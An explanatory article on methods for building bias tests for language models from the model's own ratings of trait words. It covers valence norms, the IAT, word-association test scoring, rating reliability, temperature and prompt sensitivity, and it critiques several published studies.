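# Using a language model's own ratings of trait words to build a bias test: method, reliability and circularity

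## Word valence, rating norms and word-association bias tests

Some tests of bias in language models use a list of positive words and a list of negative words. One way to make the lists is to ask the model to rate each word's positivity several times, then sort the words by average rating. Researchers then use those words to test the same model for bias.

To test whether a model favours one social group over another, a researcher can start with the model's own ratings of trait words, adjectives that describe a person's character, such as "honest" and "lazy". Using a prompt like the one in *Machine individuality* (2026), a study of how language models differ in their responses, she asks the model how positive ("good, praising") each word is. The model must reply with only a number, from 0 for not positive to 3 for strongly positive. She then asks in the same way how negative each word is.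 If the model repeatedly rates "honest" as strongly positive and "lazy" as strongly negative, she puts them on opposite lists. She then gives the model the names of the two groups and all the words in mixed order, and asks it to write one group's name next to each word. By this test, the model is biased if it writes one group's name next to the positive words and the other's next to the negative words.

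### How people rate words

A word's valence is how positive or negative it is, expressed as a number on a rating scale. Psychologists who choose words for experiments look these numbers up in valence norms, which are tables of words and their average ratings. Bellezza, Greenwald and Banaji published an early table of 399 words in 1986. *RPAM* (2026), which proposes a new measure of associations in language models, still uses that table.

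The table that Warriner and colleagues published in 2013 is far larger. *A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications* (Baes, Haslam and Vylomova, 2024) reports that 1,827 residents of the United States rated its 13,915 English words on a scale from 1 (unhappy, despairing) to 9 (happy, hopeful). A word's norm is the mean of its ratings. *Using large language models to estimate features of multi-word expressions* (Martínez, Molero and colleagues, 2024) gives norms of about 1.3 for "rapist" and about 8.5 for "vacation".

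The NRC lexicon, which Saif Mohammad of the National Research Council Canada published in 2018, uses comparisons instead of a rating scale. Raters saw four words at a time and picked the most positive and the least positive. A word's score rises with the share of its appearances in which raters picked it as most positive and falls with the share in which they picked it as least positive. Most people find it easier to say that "kind" is more positive than "tidy" than to decide whether "tidy" deserves a 6 or a 7, and a rater who would give everything high marks on a scale cannot distort the result. The drawback is that the score is relative to other words and has no natural neutral point.

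For most words, the choice of method seems to matter little. Martínez and colleagues compared the two tables on the 13,864 words they share and found a correlation of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement. A third set of human ratings, again on a scale from 1 to 9, correlated at 0.92 with Warriner's table and at 0.90 with the NRC lexicon. But tables that correlate highly over thousands of words can still disagree sharply about a few, which could affect a bias test that uses as few as sixteen.

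### Pleasant words and desirable traits

Warriner's raters judged pleasantness, or how a word made them feel. A trait word also has a social desirability, which is how good other people think it is to have the trait. The two match for "honest" and "cruel". They can differ for "powerful", which many people would like to be but don't always enjoy in others, and for "meek", which can suggest gentleness or weakness.

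Published word lists disagree on this kind of word. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026), a study of models that score images, counts "powerful" as positive, along with "dominating" and "wealthy", and "meek" as negative, along with "powerless" and "poor". These words describe what psychologists call agency, roughly a person's status and drive. *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings* (2025) counts "meek" as a positive character trait, in a group with "forgiving", "merciful" and "patient". Neither list is wrong, because the two lists classify "meek" on different dimensions. A single valence number cannot show which dimension a rater used.

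The wording of the rating prompt therefore matters. Martínez and colleagues asked GPT-4o how reading an expression "makes a person feel", a question about pleasantness. The "good, praising" prompt in *Machine individuality* comes closer to desirability. Some researchers also remove words from their lists by hand. *Ask Me Again Differently* (2025), a bias test for models that read images, gives mean valence ratings for trait words, from −2.80 for "racist" to 2.24 for "knowledgeable". It excludes "happy", "joyful" and "beautiful", among others. These three words are pleasant but describe mood or appearance more than character.

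### The Implicit Association Test

The bias test in the opening example descends from the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz introduced in 1998 to measure associations that people may not report when asked directly. The IAT times how fast people sort words. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail a recent IAT designed to test whether Dutch speakers link Straattaal, a street variety of Dutch with many words from migrants' languages, to people with a migration background.

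Each participant sorted words and first names by pressing one of two keys. In some blocks of trials, the Straattaal words shared a key with names such as Mohamed and Samira, while the Standard Dutch words shared the other key with names such as Martijn and Laura. In other blocks, the names switched keys. The test is based on the assumption that people answer faster and make fewer mistakes when they already associate the two things that share a key. The full procedure has seven blocks, three of them for practice, and the order of the pairings varies between participants.

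The result is a D-score, which compares response times under the two pairings and accounts for how much the times vary. Oldenhof and colleagues threw out responses faster than 400 milliseconds or slower than 10 seconds and added 600 milliseconds for each error. The D-score runs from −2 to 2, with 0 meaning no association. Their 83 participants averaged 0.99, a clear link between Straattaal and migration. They also gave their opinion openly, on sliders, and the two measures correlated at only 0.19.

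Psychologists have long argued about what the IAT measures. Many once read its scores as unconscious personal attitudes. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) describes a newer view, that the scores reflect what people have absorbed about which things tend to occur together around them, whatever they believe about those things. On that view, it makes sense to try a similar test on language models, which learn from how words occur together in text.

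### The word-association test for language models

*Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces the LLM Word Association Test, a bias test that uses written choices instead of response times.

The researcher first draws two target words, the names or labels that the test compares, one from each group's list. For a gender test these might be "Julia" and "Ben". The researcher then draws equal numbers of attribute words from two categories, such as family words ("home", "wedding") and career words ("office", "salary"). A test of positive and negative bias uses the positive and negative lists as its categories. The researcher shuffles the attribute words and puts them in a short prompt that asks the model to pick "Julia" or "Ben" for each word and write the name after it. Bai and colleagues give three wordings of this prompt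 in the supplement to their article, all of which forbid extra text so that a program can extract the pairs.

One such prompt and its answer make up one iteration. The researcher repeats this, normally in a fresh session, with a new draw of target words and a new order of attribute words. The researcher then averages the scores. Bai and colleagues ran 50 iterations for each combination of model and stereotype.

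They took 21 stereotypes and most of their words from existing IATs, and found biased associations for 19 of the stereotypes across eight models. In one answer, GPT-4 was given the targets "black" and "white" and sixteen words. It wrote "white" after all eight positive words, such as "marvelous" and "joyful", and "black" after all eight negative ones, such as "horrible" and "agony". On ambiguous questions from a standard bias benchmark, the same model had correctly answered 98% of the time that there was not enough information. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) used models rather than people as targets, including "GPT" and "Gemini", to test whether models favour themselves.

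Bai and colleagues warn against comparing these scores directly with human IAT scores, because a written choice and a reaction time are different kinds of evidence. Oldenhof and colleagues, who ran both tests on the same topic, add that "implicit" refers to automatic mental processing in people but mostly to an indirect way of asking when applied to models.

### The score

For each of the two categories, the researcher works out the share of attribute words that the model paired with the expected target. The score is the sum of the two shares, minus 1:

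score = (share of category 1 paired with its expected target) + (share of category 2 paired with its expected target) − 1

The score runs from −1 to 1. Bai and colleagues give an example with seven wedding-related and seven office-related words. If the model writes "Julia" after three of the wedding words and "Ben" after six of the office words, the score is 3/7 + 6/7 − 1 = 0.29.

Subtracting 1 puts the neutral point at zero. A model that picks at random gets about half of each category "right", and 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0. A model that writes "Ben" after every word gets 0 + 1 − 1, which is also 0. The score therefore counts a difference in how the model treats the two categories as bias, but not a general preference for one name.

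The equation printed in the article does not match this example. The equation divides by the number of words each target received, while the example divides by the number of words in each category. Julia received four words, three of them about weddings, and Ben received ten, six of them about the office. The printed equation therefore gives 3/4 + 6/10 − 1 = 0.35, but the article's arithmetic gives 0.29.

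If the categories are equal in size and p and q are the two category shares, the category version equals p + q − 1 and the printed equation equals (p + q − 1) / (1 − (p − q)²). The two scores always have the same sign, and they are equal when p equals q. Otherwise the printed equation gives a score at least as far from zero. It is undefined when the model writes the same target after every word, because it then divides zero by zero. Apsel and Jones define the score by category shares. Oldenhof and colleagues subtract the number of counter-stereotypical pairs from the number of stereotypical ones and divide by the total, which gives the same score as the category version when the categories are equal in size. A paper that reports "the Bai score" should state which version it used.

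### Why the score depends on the word lists

The model's answer is a list of pairs. To score it, someone has to decide which words count as positive and which as negative, and a different decision gives the same answer a different score.

A test might have eight positive and eight negative words, with "powerful" on the positive list and "meek" on the negative one. If the model writes target A after every positive word and target B after every negative word, it scores 1. A second researcher, who thinks meekness is a virtue and power a danger, swaps the two words. The model's answers stay the same, but only seven words in each category now match the expected target, so the score falls to 7/8 + 7/8 − 1 = 0.75. Four such swaps in total would bring it to 0.

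The choice of words within a category also affects the score. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the same work, includes a variant in which GPT-4 supplied synonyms for the attribute words. GPT-4 scored 0.762 on the gender-career test with the original family and career words, but 0.174 with the synonyms. Two rewordings of the instructions that kept the original words gave 0.919 and 0.897, so in this case the attribute words mattered much more than the phrasing of the prompt. Perhaps rarer words like "nuptials" and "kinfolk", which appear in the supplement's word list, are less strongly associated with the stereotype than "wedding" and "family".

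GPT-4's score on the race test, which uses very positive and very negative words, fell less, from 0.998 to 0.858, and its score on a test of gender and power rose from 0.155 to 0.563. The average over all models and stereotypes barely changed (0.243 against 0.235). These models are from early 2024, and newer ones may give different results, but the pattern is a reason to distrust any score based on a single set of words.

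### Why ask the model for the ratings

The obvious reason to use a model's ratings is that they are faster and cheaper to collect than human ones. Martínez and colleagues point out that online studies can now collect human ratings for thousands of words within weeks, at a price researchers with grant money can afford. But they used GPT-4o to rate 126,397 single words and 63,680 longer expressions, and could add new ones with little effort.

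Human norms also have gaps. Warriner's table contained 84% of the words that Baes and colleagues found near "mental health" in a collection of psychology abstracts, but only 50% of those they found near it in general American English. A researcher with an unusual list of trait words, or a list in a language without large norms, may face the same problem. Made-up words have no existing norms at all, so *Evidence for systematic semantic structure in individual letters* (2026) had three models rate the pleasantness of each one five times and averaged the results.

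Self-rated norms are valence norms produced by the same model that will later be tested with the words. The model's ratings may differ from those of Warriner's raters. Suppose a model consistently rates "meek" as positive and then writes it beside one group's name. By its own ratings, the model has paired that group with a good trait, but a researcher who took "meek" from a list of negative words would count the same answer as a bias against the group.

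## How a model's repeated ratings become positive and negative word lists

Few published studies document every step of building self-rated norms, from choosing candidate words to matching the finished lists. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (Conde, Grandury and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest guide to the rating step. Some of its advice does not apply to self-rated norms, because the advice is meant to produce ratings that match people's, whereas self-rated norms record the tested model's own.

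### Candidate words

The pool of candidates should be several times larger than the final lists, because many words will be neutral or hard to pair with a word on the other list. *Ask Me Again Differently* started from a published list of trait words and kept the 50 most positive and the 50 most negative by mean human rating. It left out words that more than five of the human raters didn't know, reasoning that a model is unlikely to learn a bias around a word people rarely use. The same filter makes sense when a model does the rating, since it will usually rate an obscure word like "pusillanimous" as readily as a common one like "kind".

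Some words also need context. "Sharp" is praise for a mind but not for a tongue, and "cold" may describe a person or a drink. The prompt should at least say that the word describes someone's character.

### The rating prompt and the scale

The prompt includes the name of the dimension, an explanation of the ends of the scale and an instruction to reply with only a number. Conde and colleagues advise adding a definition if the model might misunderstand the dimension. They also suggest including example words for each end of the scale, because otherwise the ratings may fall in a narrow range, such as 2 to 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. Martínez and colleagues gave "vacation", "fantastic" and "laugh" as examples of a 9. The drawback for self-rated norms is that examples show the model what the researcher considers positive, though examples that aren't trait words probably do less harm.

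The "good, praising" prompt in *Machine individuality* measures only positivity, so the study also collected negativity ratings and subtracted each one from the matching positivity rating to get a score from −3 to 3. A word rated 2 for positivity and 1 for negativity scores 1. This takes twice as many queries as rating positivity alone, and it gives 0 both to a word that is neither good nor bad and to one that is strongly both. A researcher can tell these words apart by keeping the two original ratings.

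Models don't always use the precision a rating scale allows. When Conde and colleagues asked GPT-4o to estimate the age at which people learn a word, it mostly gave whole years even though the prompt allowed decimals.

### Fresh sessions and the number of iterations

A model's answer can depend on anything earlier in the conversation. "Strict" may get a milder rating right after "cruel" than it would alone. Conde and colleagues therefore send each word as a new query through an API, which lets a program send prompts to a model. A chat website would keep earlier questions in the conversation and might add hidden instructions.

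Sending a long list in one prompt is cheaper but riskier. Conde and colleagues suggest having the model rate the list in two different orders. If the two sets of ratings correlate below 0.96, the words are probably affecting each other's ratings, or their ratings span too narrow a range to distinguish them reliably. Models also sometimes skip a word, and a program may then assign every later rating to the wrong word. Asking the model to write each word next to its rating shows which words it skipped, although the extra output can make the ratings worse.

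In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Zhicheng Lin (2025) also warns about software that stores a model's reply and returns it when the same prompt is sent again. Twenty identical ratings could then be one rating copied twenty times.

Lin suggests 5 to 100 iterations, depending on how much the answers vary. A researcher can also set a stopping rule in advance, such as continuing until the 95% confidence interval extends no more than 0.2 points either side of the mean on a five-point scale. *Machine individuality* used five ratings per word, and *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues, 2025) used twenty.

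### Refusals and invalid answers

Some replies contain no usable number. *Machine individuality* allowed up to three retries and treated each kind of failure differently. After a number outside the scale, the program repeated the prompt with a reminder of the valid range. After an unreadable reply, it sent the same prompt again, and if that failed, it slightly raised the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are. After a refusal, it explained the scientific purpose or asked the model to play a role. For each of the 14 word properties in the study, fewer than 3% of ratings were missing. Ogg and colleagues dropped any item that triggered a model's content filter.

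A model is more likely to refuse to rate a slur than "tidy", so dropping refused words can leave the negative list milder than the positive one. Recording refusals as 0 would be worse, because some of the harshest words would look neutral. In *Beyond BFI* (2025), a personality test in which models sort words under "comedy" or "tragedy", models occasionally answered "neutral" or "unrelated" instead. On a numerical scale, such answers should count as missing, and the researcher should report how many each word received.

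If the rating scale includes negative numbers, researchers also need to check that their program keeps the minus sign. A program that extracts only the digit from "−2" will record a 2 and may put the word on the wrong list.

### Averaging: an invented example

Suppose a model rates two words five times each on a scale from −3 to 3. It gives "kind" a 3 every time, for a mean of 3, and gives "ambitious" 2, 1, 2, 0 and 1, for a mean of 1.2. If the positive list includes every word with a mean of at least 1, both words are on it. Raising the cutoff to 1.5 removes "ambitious".

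The standard error shows how much a mean would typically vary if the researcher collected the same number of ratings again in the same way. It equals the standard deviation of the ratings divided by the square root of their number. For "ambitious" the standard deviation is 0.84, so the standard error is 0.84/√5, or about 0.37. With only five ratings, the 95% confidence interval extends 2.78 standard errors on each side of the mean, from about 0.2 to 2.2. Both cutoffs are well inside this interval, so these ratings aren't enough to decide whether "ambitious" belongs on the list.

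Lin's stopping rule would require more ratings. Its margin of 0.2 on a five-point scale is equivalent to 0.3 on a scale from −3 to 3, since each is a twentieth of the distance between the ends. If the ratings of "ambitious" kept varying as much as they do now, it would take about 30 ratings to reach that margin.

All five ratings of "kind" were 3, so its standard error is zero. That makes the rating look more certain than five samples can establish, because a model that gave some other answer 45% of the time would still produce five 3s in about one of every twenty sets of five.

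### Random error and stable error

A simple model of the ratings treats each one as the model's stable score for the word plus random error:

rating = stable score + random error

If the errors are independent with mean zero and variance σ², the error in the mean of k ratings has variance σ²/k. The estimated variance for "ambitious" is 0.7, so the mean of five ratings has an error variance of 0.14 and a standard error of 0.37. With twenty ratings, these fall to 0.035 and 0.19.

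A stable score can still be wrong. If the wording of the prompt makes the model rate every competitive trait 0.8 too high, each rating of "ambitious" includes the same extra 0.8, and so does their mean. Averaging five thousand ratings would make the mean very precise without removing this error.

The Spearman-Brown formula describes what averaging does for a whole set of words. Let r be the reliability of a single rating, meaning the share of the variance between words that comes from differences in their stable scores. Averaging leaves those differences alone and divides the error variance by k, so the reliability of the mean is:

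reliability of k ratings = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If a single rating has a reliability r of 0.6, the average of five ratings has a reliability of 3/3.4, or 0.88, and the average of twenty has a reliability of 12/12.4, or 0.97. The first four extra ratings raise reliability much more than the next fifteen do.

Conde and colleagues rearrange the formula to find how many human raters a study needs, but their example contains a mistake. If 12 raters give a reliability of 0.6, reaching 0.8 requires 2.67 times as many, or 32 raters. They calculate 1.6 times as many, or about 19.

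High reliability across a whole pool can also hide uncertainty about single words. A pool that includes "honest" and "cruel" has such large differences between words that its reliability will be high even if the rating of "ambitious" moves back and forth across the cutoff. The standard error is more useful for decisions about borderline words.

### Why iterations are not independent raters

When one model rates "ambitious" twenty times, each rating is drawn from the same answer probabilities, which come from the same training. Repeating the prompt therefore gives a more precise estimate of how that model answers it, but doesn't add other opinions. Ratings from twenty people would, because their experiences with the word differ. Some, for example, have worked for an ambitious boss.

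Ogg and colleagues called each complete run a "participant" and compared the runs with human raters of the same words and pictures. In every comparison, ratings of an item varied less across the model's runs than across people. Conde and colleagues leave open how to analyse 100 answers from one model, and suggest that a single answer may be closer to the average of several people's answers than to one person's.

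Zhicheng Lin uses the term "pseudoreplication" for analysing a model's repeated answers as if they came from independent participants. This makes results look far more certain than they are. Researchers can easily avoid the problem with self-rated norms by averaging the iterations into one score per word and describing the data as twenty ratings per word from one model, not as a sample of twenty participants. Measuring how much models differ requires ratings from other models.

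### Temperature

At temperature 0, a model gives its most probable answer almost every time. Small differences can still appear because of rounding and the way providers split the computation between processors. Providers also update their models, which can change the ratings. Martínez and colleagues set the temperature to 0 so that others could reproduce their ratings, but two versions of GPT-4o released less than three months apart gave slightly different estimates.

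Even perfect repeatability at temperature 0 would not show that the ratings are valid, because a model given a badly worded prompt can repeat the same wrong number every time. Using temperature 0 also hides how close the model was to giving a different rating. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model rates "ambitious" 2 with a probability of 45%, 1 with 35% and 0 with 20%. The average of many ratings would be about 1.25, so the word would fail a cutoff of 1.5. At temperature 0 the model would return 2 every time, and the word would pass.

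In *Machine individuality*, the mean of five ratings at temperature 1 matched human norms better than one rating at temperature 0 for all ten models and all 14 word properties, though the correlation rose by only 0.032 on average. Some providers also report the probability of each possible answer, which lets a researcher calculate the average without repeating the prompt. Martínez and colleagues did this for ratings of how concrete expressions are. GPT-4o's most probable rating for "shoot a film" was 4, but 3 was also likely, so the weighted average was 3.66. The weighted averages correlated slightly better with human ratings than the most probable ratings did (0.81 against 0.80).

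Repeatability at temperature 1 is more informative. Baihan Lin's *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) combined 11 models with different prompts and scoring methods to make 880 automatic raters, and applied them to 189 interviews. Raters whose separate runs at temperature 1 agreed more also tended to match the patients' own questionnaires better, with a correlation of 0.76 across raters. The correlation was 0.71 for agreement between reworded prompts, but only 0.02 for how well a rater's scores for different symptoms fitted together. These ratings were of long interviews, so they bear only indirectly on single words, but they do suggest that a word's rating is less trustworthy if it changes from run to run. A steady rating can still be wrong.

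### Wording, scale direction and word order

A researcher has to vary the prompt and see whether the ratings change, because repeating one prompt can't reveal an error that the prompt causes.

The most direct evidence on valence suggests that the direction of the scale matters little. When Martínez and colleagues reversed their scale to run from 9 to 1, correlations with human ratings fell by only 0.01 to 0.02. Averaging the two directions brought no improvement. Reversing the scale could still have moved a few borderline words across a cutoff.

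In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) tested how the choice of rating scale affects a model's ratings. They had five recent models rate the sentiment of film reviews, the toxicity of online comments and the political leaning of news sentences on 16 scales. The scales differed in the number of points, in whether they allowed decimals and in whether they included negative numbers. Changing one of these features shifted ratings by about a tenth of the scale on average and put about 20% of texts in a different third of the scale.

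Sentiment, the closest of the three to valence, was the most stable, with 8% to 10% of reviews changing category. Dividing a scale from −3 to 3 into thirds puts the boundaries at −1 and 1, so a review changing category is similar to a word crossing a cutoff of 1. Some of the movement may be random variation, because the models ran at their default or recommended settings rather than at temperature 0. Detailed scoring instructions made almost no difference to the instability.

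Negative numbers caused the most trouble for toxicity, which runs from none to a lot and has no opposite. Jo and colleagues recommend scales without negative numbers for such qualities. This favours the separate positivity and negativity prompts of *Machine individuality*, whose scales each run from absent to strong. People also gave different answers depending on the numbers. In an experiment by Tourangeau, Couper and Conrad that Jo and colleagues cite, they answered more positively on scales labelled −3 to +3 than on scales labelled 1 to 7.

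Letters seem riskier than digits. When Baihan Lin reversed the answer letters, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", the share of patients that the typical model flagged as depressed changed by 21 percentage points, and in one case by 85. Models also rated more accurately with digits than with letters in either order. *AuAu* (2026), a test of authoritarian attitudes in language models, found that reversing the answer options moved scores by only about 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1, but this is an average over several models, so shifts in opposite directions may have cancelled out.

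Changes to the prompt can have larger effects in other kinds of test. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes research on moral judgement in which changing option labels, the order of definitions and other details could change a model's answers more than 70% of the time. *Ask Me Again Differently* asked image-reading models about each trait in five ways, including "Is the person in the image" and "Does the person look", each followed by the trait, and found that the wording affected the results. Such changes probably affect valence ratings of single words less, since most trait words are clearly good or bad, but words near the cutoff are at risk of being classified differently.

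The practical answer is to spread the ratings over several prompts. If stable errors vary between prompts with variance τ² and random errors have variance σ², the mean of m prompts with k ratings each has an error variance of:

τ²/m + σ²/(m × k)

If σ² is 0.7, as for "ambitious", and τ² is 0.2, an invented value, then twenty ratings from one prompt have an error variance of 0.2 + 0.035 and a standard error of 0.48. Splitting the twenty ratings equally across four prompts lowers the variance to 0.05 + 0.035 and the standard error to 0.29. The four prompts could combine two wordings with two scale directions, and the researcher would convert all ratings to the same direction before averaging them. If several words share a prompt, their order should change each time, as in *Beyond BFI*. Averaging across prompts does not remove errors that all the prompts share.

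### Choosing the cutoff

A researcher can set the cutoff by score, for example at least 1.5 for positive words and at most −1.5 for negative ones, or by rank, as *Ask Me Again Differently* does by taking the 50 highest-rated and 50 lowest-rated words. Martínez and colleagues suggest ranks may be safer for some purposes, because GPT-4o's valence ratings are distributed differently from people's. Its concreteness ratings also clustered around whole numbers. When ratings cluster this way, many words can score exactly 2, so "at least 2" and "more than 2" can produce very different lists. A cutoff between whole numbers avoids this.

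A stricter rule might require a word's mean to be at least two standard errors beyond the cutoff. "Ambitious" has a mean of 1.2, and two standard errors are 0.75, so it would fail even a cutoff of 1 (1.2 − 0.75 = 0.45). This rule keeps words that the model rates clearly and consistently, but the first words it removes will often be those on which published lists disagree, such as "meek" and "powerful". Most of the remaining words will be ones like "honest" and "cruel", which the researcher could have classified with little help from the model's ratings.

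Choosing the words with the highest average ratings favours words that scored high partly by chance. Having the model rate the chosen words again gives a fairer estimate of their strength. The researcher should fix the cutoff before running the bias test, because choosing it afterwards could distort the bias score.

### Matching the two lists

The lists should have the same number of words, which makes the bias score easier to interpret, and should be about equally strong. If the positive words average 2.6 and the negative words −1.4, the test compares high praise with mild criticism, and a model might assign the two lists differently because of that difference alone. The researcher can pair each positive word with a negative word about as far from zero, such as one rated 2.4 with one rated −2.3, and drop any word without a match.

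The words in each pair should also be about equally common, which the researcher can check in a word-frequency table. Rarer words tend to split into more tokens, the chunks in which models read text. If the positive list has everyday words like "kind" and the negative list has rare ones like "perfidious", a difference in the model's answers could reflect how familiar the words are as well as how good or bad they are. Pairs that match on both strength and frequency can be hard to find, so the researcher may need to add candidate words and have the model rate them using the same prompts.

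## A study that asked models to rate words before an association test

Apsel and Jones had four language models rate the valence of eight words, then used those words as the targets in a word-association test. This comes close to self-rated norms, but they used the ratings as a check before the test, not to build the positive and negative lists. The attribute words in those lists, such as "joy" and "racism", came from an earlier experiment with people.

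### Bias scores with and without reasoning

The study mainly tested whether models give less biased answers when they reason, working through intermediate steps before the final answer. The first experiment used 15 stereotypes from Bai and colleagues, with 50 iterations for each combination of stereotype, model and reasoning setting. Turning reasoning on cut the mean bias score from 0.413 to 0.130 for OpenAI's GPT models and from 0.589 to 0.181 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Scores hardly changed for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.519 to 0.491) and Meta's Llama 3.3 (0.462 to 0.461).

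These comparisons are better for Claude and Gemini, which have a setting that turns reasoning on and off, than for GPT and Llama. For GPT, Apsel and Jones compared two different models, GPT-4.1 without reasoning and o3 with it. Llama has no reasoning setting, so they added "let's think step by step" to its prompt, but the prompt still told the model not to write any additional text. Llama may therefore not have reasoned, which would explain why six of its 15 scores were identical to three decimal places in both conditions.

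The means also hide large changes in both directions. With reasoning on, Gemini's score on the age stereotype fell from 0.868 to 0.104, while GPT's rose from 0.467 to 0.752. Claude's score on body weight went from −0.131 to −0.719 because it paired "fat" with positive words more often. This lowers Claude's mean even though the new score is further from neutral.

### Neutral words that keep good or bad company

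Reasoning might weaken every association a model has learned from how words occur together. Or it might weaken only social associations, because developers train models to avoid social bias. To tell these explanations apart, Apsel and Jones needed words unrelated to social groups that have positive or negative associations but that a model rates as neutral when asked directly.

The words came from *Implicit Bias Reflects the Company That Words Keep* (Hauser and Schwarz, 2022). That study is about semantic prosody, the tendency of some neutral words to appear mostly near positive words or mostly near negative ones. People rate "cause" at 5.1 on a scale from 1 to 9, almost exactly neutral, but the words that most often follow it include "death", "damage", "pain" and "cancer". They rate "restore" at 5.9, and the words that most often follow it include "order", "confidence", "balance" and "health".

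Hauser and Schwarz chose four verbs that tend to appear with positive words ("provide", "gain", "guarantee" and "restore") and four that tend to appear with negative words ("cause", "commit", "peddle" and "ease"). "Ease" is on the negative list because people usually ease something unpleasant, such as pain. For each verb, they averaged the valence of the 100 words that most commonly appear within four words after it. The average was 6.10 for the positive group and 3.90 for the negative group.

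Next, 78 students sorted nouns as positive or negative, seeing a verb just before each noun. Verbs that usually appear with positive words helped them sort positive nouns, and verbs that usually appear with negative words helped them sort negative nouns. Control verbs that had the same ratings as these eight verbs, but did not usually appear with clearly positive or negative words, had no such effect. The controls matter because the two groups of four verbs differed slightly in their ratings, which might otherwise have explained the result.

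The words that usually appear around a word can also affect what people infer from it. In a later review, Hauser and Schwarz (2023) describe an experiment about a made-up medical outcome, "endocrination of abdominal lipid tissue". People judged the outcome worse when they read that something "caused" it than when they read that something "produced" it.

### What the models' ratings showed

Apsel and Jones had the models rate the eight verbs with reasoning off and the temperature set to 0. They do not print the rating prompt, the scale or the number of ratings per word, though repeated ratings would probably have added little at that temperature. They adapted the prompt from Trott (2024). In *Can large language models help augment English psycholinguistic datasets?*, Trott gave GPT-4 almost the same instructions as human raters, used a 1-to-9 valence scale and sent each item separately.

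For each model, the researchers compared the average ratings of the two groups with a t-test. The t-value is the difference between the averages divided by its standard error. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the groups did not really differ, and a result is usually called significant if p is below 0.05. With four words per group, dividing t by √2 expresses the difference between the averages in standard deviations, so the models can be compared with the human ratings that Hauser and Schwarz used.

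| Rater | t | p for eight words | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.083 | 0.32 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.686 | 0.14 | 1.19 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.698 | 0.14 | 1.20 |
| People | 1.87 | 0.11 | 1.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.782 | 0.03 | 1.97 |

Apsel and Jones report no significant difference for any model. For Claude they give a p-value of 0.069, but a standard t-test on eight words with a t of 2.782 gives 0.032, which is significant. They may have used Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different variances and gives 0.069 if all four words in one group received the same rating.

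Even without the problem with Claude, this is weak evidence that the models rated the two groups alike. With only eight words in total, a difference must reach 1.73 standard deviations to be significant. If the true difference were one standard deviation, which is large, the test would detect it only about 22% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take about 17 words per group. Running more iterations wouldn't fix this, because it only makes each word's rating more precise.

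The test also doesn't show that the words are neutral. If a model rated all eight verbs 7 out of 9, the groups would not differ, but every word would be positive. The article gives no average ratings, so a reader can't rule this out. A better check would report the averages and use an equivalence test, which tests whether the difference between the groups is smaller than a limit the researcher chose in advance.

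With self-rated norms, the two lists must instead differ clearly. This is much easier to show with few words, because the gap in ratings between words like "honest" and "cruel" is many times larger than the variation within each list.

### The gap between ratings and associations

Each prompt in the association test used two target verbs, one from each group, such as "restore" and "cause". It also used six positive attribute words, including "comedy" and "sunshine", and six negative ones, including "greed" and "nightmares". As in the first experiment, there were 50 iterations for each model and reasoning setting.

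Without reasoning, the models tended to put verbs that usually appear with positive words next to positive words, and verbs that usually appear with negative words next to negative words. Over the 200 answers from the four models, the mean score was significantly above zero (t = 5.701), by about 0.4 standard deviations. Turning reasoning on made no significant difference (p = 0.31), and the scores of GPT and Claude rose slightly. Apsel and Jones conclude that reasoning may reduce social bias specifically, rather than associations in general.

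Apsel and Jones also conclude that the models, like people, have associations with these verbs that their direct ratings don't show. The evidence for this is less convincing. The ratings gave eight data points per model, while the association test gave 200 answers in total, so the same mild preference could easily be significant in the second test and not in the first. The 200 answers also came from only four models and the same eight verbs, so they are less informative than 200 independent observations. The test left out the control verbs, so a small difference in how positive the models consider the two groups could explain the associations. Rerunning it with the controls would help to settle this.

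If the gap is real, it could affect tests that use self-rated norms. A model may rate "forgiving" as clearly positive, although the word often appears near words for wrongs and betrayals. In an association test, the model might write "forgiving" next to the same group's name as the negative words, and the score would count this as an unfavourable answer. Researchers can look for such words by checking which attribute words the model repeatedly pairs differently from the rest of their list.

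The target words can cause a similar problem. "Gemini" is a constellation and a zodiac sign as well as an AI model, and these other meanings may have their own associations. Asking the model to rate the target words before the test, as Apsel and Jones did, would show whether it already rates one label more positively. Direct ratings could still miss some associations.

Other studies have compared direct answers with associations. Oldenhof and colleagues gave language models both an association test and a rating task about Straattaal. The models consistently associated Straattaal with people with a migration background, and their direct ratings followed a similar pattern to those of human participants. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) found that 24 models strongly associated altruism with positive words, described themselves as altruistic 77.5% of the time on average, and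 acted altruistically 65.6% of the time. An association can therefore also be stronger than a model's self-report.

Part of any such gap may arise because the two measures cover different things. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) reduces this problem by turning the items of its association test into statements, which the same model then rates from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". A similar check for self-rated norms would be to ask the model directly whether each trait word describes one group better than the other.

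### Rating with one reasoning setting and testing with another

In the Apsel and Jones study, the reasoning models took the association test, but only the models without reasoning rated the verbs. For GPT, GPT-4.1 rated the verbs and a different model, o3, took the test with reasoning. The study therefore did not test the claim that reasoning models show these associations even though they rate the words as neutral.

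Since reasoning changed some bias scores so much, it might also change valence ratings, though the study did not compare ratings with reasoning on and off. If it does, ratings collected with one setting may not describe the same model with the other. For example, if a model rated "submissive" −1.2 without reasoning and −2.1 with it, a cutoff of −1.5 would put the word on the negative list only with reasoning. If the researcher makes a new list for each setting, a change in the bias score could come from the different words, different associations or both.

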